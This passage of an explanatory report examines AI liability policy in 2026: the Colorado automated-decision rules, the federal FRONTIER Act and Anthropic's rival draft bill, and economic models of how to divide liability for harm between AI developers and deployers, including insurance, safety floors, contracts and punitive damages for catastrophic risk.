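
The state attorney general enforces the law, which gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. These terms give companies little reason to fix a problem before the attorney general finds it, although an applicant can still bring a claim under existing discrimination law.

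Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the duty to comply. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

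Enforcement is also somewhat uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of a lawsuit xAI filed in April against the earlier law. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still advised companies on 20 November to prepare for 1 January.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main federal AI safety bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a highly capable model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits. The largest would also need regular assessments by government-licensed evaluators. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan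 lead the bill, which has been with House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Federal and participating state attorneys general could seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation of these rules by a company. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and a company that ignored the order could owe up to $10 million a day. These powers could make a developer use its control over a model before anyone is hurt, which a claim for damages cannot do directly.

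Licensed evaluators would get broad immunity from lawsuits, except over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2026). That immunity might attract more evaluators, but a merely careless one would face few consequences beyond losing its licence.

The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence and product liability claims should survive. They could also regulate deployers and users, and protect children. AB 316 would probably survive too, since it concerns none of the three restricted subjects.

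Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the bill, prefers uniform national standards to separate rules in fifty states, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, objects that the bill would override state safeguards years before the new system of evaluators is ready. The bill could easily meet his objection by keeping the state rules until the evaluators start work.

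In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it available.

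*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft preserves "the role of state common law on liability" and that falling below the threshold would not absolve a company. He defended a meaningful standard of proof as a guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. Anthropic has a real reason to fear such abuse after the Pentagon's campaign against it, but it also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to block.

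Cimino's assurance covers claims for compensation but does not fully answer the critics. According to Hashim, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A state court could then make a developer pay damages after a disaster but could not order it to withdraw the model beforehand. A right to damages is a poor substitute for that power when the risk is catastrophic, because no developer could pay for the worst outcomes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state powers.

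Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would help the patient on warfarin much. A single hospital admission is far below their thresholds, so her claim would still depend on state law. The audits might reveal how carefully a developer tests its updates, but they would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and probably not on whether the model mentions bleeding.

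## Which allocation rewards investment in safety

The EU directive lets an injured person recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer, while the AI LEAD Act would place most of the cost on the developer. Economists judge such rules mainly by how they affect what companies do before anyone gets hurt. A good rule leads each company to take the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

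### Two precautions against a $10 million harm

Suppose a hospital group deploys a chatbot built on a developer's model, and each year there is a 4 per cent chance that the chatbot will cause $10 million of harm to patients. The expected harm (probability times loss) is $400,000 a year. The developer can halve the risk by spending $50,000 on a fix to the model. The hospital group, as deployer, can halve it by spending $40,000 on monitoring the chatbot's answers. If both act, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

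Steven Shavell, who helped develop the economic analysis of accident law, compares rules by their effect on total social welfare. In this example, that means adding the cost of prevention to the expected harm. We assume for now that each company can pay any judgment, that the two cannot bargain with each other, and that lawsuits cost nothing.

| Who pays for the harm | Developer's fix | Deployer's monitoring | Chance of harm | Prevention plus expected harm |
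|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | No | No | 4% | $400,000 |
| Deployer | No | Yes | 2% | $240,000 |
| Developer | Yes | No | 2% | $250,000 |
| Either company, if negligent | Yes | Yes | 1% | $190,000 |
| Developer, unless the deployer failed to monitor | Yes | Yes | 1% | $190,000 |

A liable deployer monitors because $40,000 of monitoring cuts its expected damages by $200,000. But the deployer cannot change the model, and the developer has no reason to. If the developer is liable instead, it fixes the model, but the deployer stops monitoring.

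A common proposal is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. According to *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022), an EU expert group recommended in 2019 placing losses from new technologies on that party or on the one that can insure most cheaply. In the example, the deployer is the cheapest cost avoider by $10,000, but making it solely liable leaves a worthwhile fix undone. The principle identifies the best single party, so it works less well when two should act.

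The answer can also change with the number of customers. If ten hospital groups use the same model and face the same risk, one $50,000 fix protects them all for $5,000 each, while monitoring would still cost each group $40,000.

Under a negligence rule, both companies act because each pays only if it skipped a reasonable precaution. If the deployer monitors and the developer skips the fix, the developer saves $50,000 but faces $200,000 in expected damages. But once both act, neither owes anything for the remaining 1 per cent risk, and patients bear an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Li and colleagues warn that AI may increase the number of accidents in which everyone behaved properly. A negligence rule also requires a court to find out that the fix existed and what it would have cost.

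The rule in the table's last row avoids the gap in compensation. The deployer monitors to escape liability, and the developer makes the fix because it pays for whatever harm remains. However, the court has to establish whether the deployer monitored, and a deployer might pay for useless monitoring just to shift liability to the developer.

Dividing the damages by a fixed percentage can also work, but only within narrow limits. Once one company has acted, the other's precaution prevents a further $100,000 of expected harm. The developer therefore needs to bear at least 50 per cent of the damages to justify spending $50,000, and the deployer at least 40 per cent to justify spending $40,000. A split of 55 to 45 gets both to act. If the developer's precaution cost $70,000, it would still be worth taking, but no split would get both to act, because the developer would need to bear at least 70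 per cent and the deployer would still need to bear at least 40 per cent.

### Bargaining around the rule

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement no matter which of them the law holds responsible. Suppose the deployer is liable and already monitors. The developer's fix would save it another $100,000, so it can pay the developer $75,000 for the fix, leaving each of them $25,000 better off. If the developer is liable instead, it can pay the deployer to monitor. The law then affects which company is richer but not how safe the chatbot is.

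The patients take no part in this bargain. Their absence does no harm as long as the law makes one of the companies pay for the patients' entire loss, because the companies then bargain over the full $10 million.

Such a bargain requires good information and low transaction costs. Li and colleagues argue that AI supply chains often lack both. A deployer that pays $75,000 for a fix it cannot inspect may get nothing for its money. A guarantee from the developer would help, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms offer little of that kind.

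Contracts can also undo a good liability rule. If the law makes the developer liable but a solvent deployer has agreed to indemnify it, the developer saves nothing by making the fix, just as if the deployer had been liable. If the developer instead adds $200,000 to its annual fee to cover expected damages, it still keeps whatever it saves by preventing harm. Passing liability on through an indemnity is therefore worse for safety than passing it on through the price.

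A law against such indemnities does the most good where deployers cannot check the developer's safety work. It matters less where deployers can check that work and both companies can pay, because the companies could still agree on who should take which precaution.

### A deployer with only $1 million

Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets replaces the hospital group and is solely liable. A $10 million judgment can cost it no more than $1 million, so its expected loss is $40,000 a year instead of $400,000. Monitoring would save it $20,000 and cost $40,000, so it does not monitor. It also will not pay $50,000 for a fix that would save it $20,000. The developer does nothing either, because it is not liable. The chance of harm stays at 4 per cent, and if the harm occurs, patients lose at least $9 million.

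Bargaining does not help, because the two companies together have only $1 million to lose.

One solution is to make the developer liable for whatever the deployer cannot pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) cites a 2005 study by Hay and Spier that found this may be desirable for products whose users injure others. In the example, the developer would owe $9 million of any judgment, so the fix would save it $180,000 a year. With the fix in place, monitoring would save the developer a further $90,000. It would gain by paying the start-up $40,000 to monitor, or by making monitoring a condition of access, provided it could check that the start-up complied.

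An indemnity from the start-up could not easily undo this rule, because it would be worth at most $1 million. But the developer might refuse to serve start-ups, much as chemical companies stopped supplying implant makers in the 1990s.

### Insurance and the 2026 exclusions

Insurance can also pay victims when the deployer cannot. An insurer that covered the whole $10 million would need to charge about $400,000 a year plus its own costs, or about $200,000 plus costs if the deployer monitored the answers. The discount of about $200,000 is five times the cost of monitoring. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the deployer is monitoring, it cannot offer the discount, and the deployer may stop monitoring because the insurer will pay anyway.

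The start-up has little financial reason to buy this policy, since its own expected loss is just $40,000. A legislature would have to require the insurance, as it does for motorists.

Some insurers are moving to exclude this risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. Each insurer decides whether to use such clauses, so not every business will lose cover.

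When insurers exclude harm caused by AI, the effect on safety depends on how much the deployer has to lose. A hospital group with $50 million and no insurance has a strong reason to monitor, because it will pay for any harm itself. A start-up with $1 million has no more reason to monitor than before, and its injured patients lose the policy that might have paid them. If the law also required AI insurance, widespread exclusions would work like a ban. That could be sensible for a dangerous product, but insurers may also refuse to cover a fairly safe one because they have too few past claims to set a price.

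### How a weak safety standard can backfire

A government can require a minimum level of safety beforehand instead of deciding who pays after an accident. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a minimum imposed only on deployers can make products less safe. PNAS published the research in 2026.

In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the product to safety level *b₀*. The deployer can then raise it to *b₁*, the safety of the finished product. Safer products earn more, at a rate of *r* for each unit of safety. The developer receives a share *δ* of this revenue and the deployer receives the rest. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds:

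- Developer's profit = *δ* × *r* × *b₁* − *c₀* × *b₀*²
- Deployer's profit = (1 − *δ*) × *r* × *b₁* − *c₁* × (*b₁* − *b₀*)²

If revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the companies split it in equal fixed shares, and the cost coefficients *c₀* and *c₁* are both 1, then each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product. Adding an amount *x* costs *x*², so the marginal cost is 2*x*. Each company stops when this reaches 1, at *x* = 0.5. The finished product has a safety level of 1.0, and each company makes a profit of 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

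Now suppose the law requires the deployer to bring the finished product to a safety level of at least 0.9, which is below the 1.0 the companies already reach. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.9 whatever the starting point. If the developer does nothing, it has no costs and earns 0.9, which is more than the 0.75 it made before. The deployer then has to supply all the safety itself, at a cost of 0.9² = 0.81. Its profit is only 0.09, but that is still better than leaving the market. The requirement therefore lowers safety from 1.0 to 0.9.

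A smaller cut would be less profitable. If the developer contributes anything up to 0.4, the deployer still stops at 0.9, so the developer's spending only reduces the deployer's costs.

The table compares this with a floor on the developer alone and with floors on both.

| Floor on developer | Floor on finished product | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
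|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A floor of 0.6 on the developer raises safety because the deployer still finds it profitable to add 0.5. With floors on both, safety rises further and both companies make more money than they did without regulation. Neither would have done the extra work voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half the revenue. With both floors in place, each company can count on the other to do its part.

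With these numbers, a floor on the deployer alone backfires only if it is between 0.75 and 1.0. A lower floor changes nothing. A floor of 1.2 would raise safety to 1.2, but the developer would contribute only about 0.1 and the deployer would make no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share and costs have this quadratic form.

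The finding is about a safety floor, not a liability rule. Laufer writes in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. Under a floor, the deployer has to make up any shortfall the developer leaves, and it gains nothing from the law by doing more. Suppose instead that the deployer has to pay for harm, and each extra unit of safety reduces its expected damages by 0.2. It now gains 1.2 per unit and adds 0.6 instead of 0.5. The developer still adds 0.5, because adding less would make the finished product less safe and reduce the developer's own revenue. Total safety rises to 1.1, provided the deployer stays in business.

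Negligence works more like a minimum requirement, since a company that meets the required standard owes nothing. If courts expected deployers to deliver a certain level of safety and expected nothing of developers, a developer could similarly cut its own safety work.

### Why another model finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses one developer that sells to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. The deployers bear the fines and reputational damage when a chatbot misbehaves. The developer first invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers then decide how much safety work to add.

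In this model, a floor below what the deployers already achieve has no effect. A higher floor makes them do more, and the developer does at least as much as before. According to Tsoy, this differs from the earlier result because Laufer and colleagues simplified costs and did not directly model competition and bargaining.

The timing of the negotiation seems especially important. In Laufer's model, the companies agree on their shares before the developer does its safety work. If the developer then cuts that work from 0.5 to 0, it keeps its share and the deployer pays for the difference. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate after that work, so a developer that has left more for its customers to do must accept a lower fee.

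The developer may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its work. If a fix costs $300,000 and saves each of the ten hospital groups $100,000, it is worth $1 million in total. But if the developer can capture only 20 per cent of the savings through its fees, it would receive $200,000 and would not make the fix. The ten groups would gain by paying for it together, but each negotiates separately.

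Deployers, by contrast, usually invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, partly because a safer product attracts customers from rivals. The extra safety may still be good for the public, since industry profit does not reflect all the harm to consumers.

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable. If the law moves part of an existing liability from the deployers to the developer, fees rise while safety investment and profits stay the same. This is Coase's result again, and it similarly assumes that the companies can negotiate the deployer's safety work along with the fee. New liability encourages investment to the extent that companies can avoid the cost by making the model safer. Unavoidable costs reduce profits and can reduce investment.

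### When customers cannot see the developer's work

De Chiara and colleagues assume that customers know roughly how accurate the technology is but cannot see how much a particular developer has done to improve it. In their model, an expert such as a doctor asks an AI system whether to go ahead with a risky treatment. The system is either reliable or hallucinating, in which case its answer is no better than a coin toss. The doctor can pay to check the answer, but checking catches only some hallucinations.

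If the doctor is liable for harm to the patient, she has good reason to check when checking is worthwhile and to avoid treatments that are too risky. But the developer does nothing to improve accuracy, because it cannot charge more for an improvement its customers cannot see and someone else pays for the harm.

If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce the damages it pays. The doctor may then follow the system's advice without checking it, because the developer will pay if the advice is wrong. Concern for her reputation and her patients may still make her careful.

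Operator liability can therefore be the better rule only if it leads the operator to monitor. In one numerical illustration, where checking catches 80 per cent of hallucinations, the formulas imply that operator liability produces more total value when the technology is reliable between roughly 14 and 65 per cent of the time without further investment. Above that range, developer liability is better. The numbers are invented, but a shift towards developer liability as models improve is plausible, because constant checking becomes less valuable relative to further improvements by the developer.

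The model also includes the rule that did well in the hospital example, which makes the developer liable only if the operator has checked the answer. This rule can lead to too much checking, since the doctor may check mainly to avoid liability. When the technology is so reliable that she stops checking anyway, she remains liable and the developer again has no reason to invest in safety.

Better checking by the doctor can make the AI less accurate. If the doctor catches more hallucinations, the developer expects to pay for fewer of them and may invest less in preventing them.

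People overseeing an AI system may also miss many of its errors. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) argues that human oversight struggles with rare errors, which may not appear in a sample, and with harms that happen too fast for anyone to intervene. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies, a nurse who reviews 50 replies a week will see one about every 20 weeks. Making the deployer liable will not make such monitoring much more effective.

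### Which assumptions fit AI companies?

The three models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they describe different rules and different markets.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy | De Chiara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law changes | Minimum safety | Minimum safety; also who bears accident costs | Who pays for harm |
| Can customers see the developer's safety work? | Yes | Yes | No |
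| When do the companies settle the price? | Before the developer's safety work | After it | The developer sets it when it makes its hidden investment |
| Do deployers compete? | No | Yes | No |

A small clinic that pays a published price is closest to the deployer in De Chiara's model, since it cannot see most of the developer's testing. Laufer's timing also fits a hosted AI model fairly well, because the developer can keep changing the AI model after the clinic signs. A large hospital group that tests each version and renegotiates every year is closer to Tsoy's deployers. The best liability rule could therefore differ between the clinic and the hospital group, even if they use the same AI model.

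Making developers' safety work visible would help in several of these situations. De Chiara and colleagues find that if customers can observe accuracy, operator liability leads to efficient use and investment, because the developer can charge more for a more accurate system. Independent test results could help customers in the real market observe accuracy. They would not help if the deployer could not pay for the harm, since it would then have less reason to buy the safer model.

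None of the three models uses data on how AI companies responded to a change in the law. The models are more useful for showing how a rule could fail than for predicting how much safer or more dangerous it would make a product.

### The case for leaving it to contract

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, thinks contracts are the best way for companies that deal with each other to divide liability for foreseeable harms. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), he suggests that AI systems could negotiate these contracts quickly for each customer. A developer might cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but take on much less of the risk for a hospital. In exchange for taking part, the developer would be protected from ordinary injury lawsuits.

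The main attraction of contracts is that their price and terms could match the risk. Standard contracts treat very different customers alike because individual negotiation costs too much, but AI could change that by negotiating cheaply. A promised payment could also be more predictable than a lawsuit, in which one victim wins a fortune and another gets nothing. Ball would let legislators set minimum terms and would require developers to publish basic information about their models, which would help with the problem of hidden safety work.

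The best objection, which a reader raised under the essay, is that bystanders have no contract with the developer. Ball says the contracts could include compensation for them, but the developer and the deployer would then choose how much to pay people who have no say in the contract. Suppose they promised outsiders a total of $1 million for the $10 million harm in the first example. The fix and the monitoring would then each save them at most $20,000 a year, so they would take neither precaution. The result is the same as with the $1 million start-up, even if both companies are rich.

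Legislators could solve the problem by requiring the contracts to cover the victims' whole loss, but the law would then set the companies' total liability and the contracts would only divide it between them. Contracts are well suited to dividing liability when both companies can pay and can check each other's work.

Ball accepts that his system would not suit catastrophic harms, such as an accidental pandemic. He also doubts that liability alone would do much to prevent them, because managers tend to disregard such extreme risks. He suggests technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

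### Harms too large for anyone to pay

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, is more optimistic that liability can prevent extreme harms. Ordinary damages fail to deter these harms because even a very rich developer could not pay them in full if the harm were large enough.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion in damages. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected damages are only $5 million. A precaution that cost $20 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year, but it would save the developer only $2.5 million, so the developer would not take it.

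Weil proposes making the developer pay for some of this risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also caused a minor accident about once every ten years, $950 million in punitive damages each time would average out to the missing $95 million a year. The developer would then have a reason to spend the $20 million before a catastrophe happened.

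The most serious objection is that a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right award would be $9.5 million instead of $950 million, and a jury would have little evidence for choosing between them. American courts also limit how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, so a huge award for a minor accident might not survive an appeal. Tesla is making that argument in its appeal.

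The proposal also relies on smaller accidents coming first and on someone reporting them. A danger that gives no warning would produce no punitive damages until it was too late. A developer facing a $950 million penalty would have a strong reason to hide a near miss.

Strict liability for the developer is easier to defend for extreme harms than for ordinary mistakes. A clinic can have a nurse check answers about painkillers, but it can do little about a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Where only the developer can take the important precautions, making it liable is less likely to discourage others from being careful. But liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay, which is why Weil would also require it to carry insurance. No insurer could cover a $1 trillion loss, but one that had to pay the first few billion dollars would have good reason to inspect the model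 before its release.
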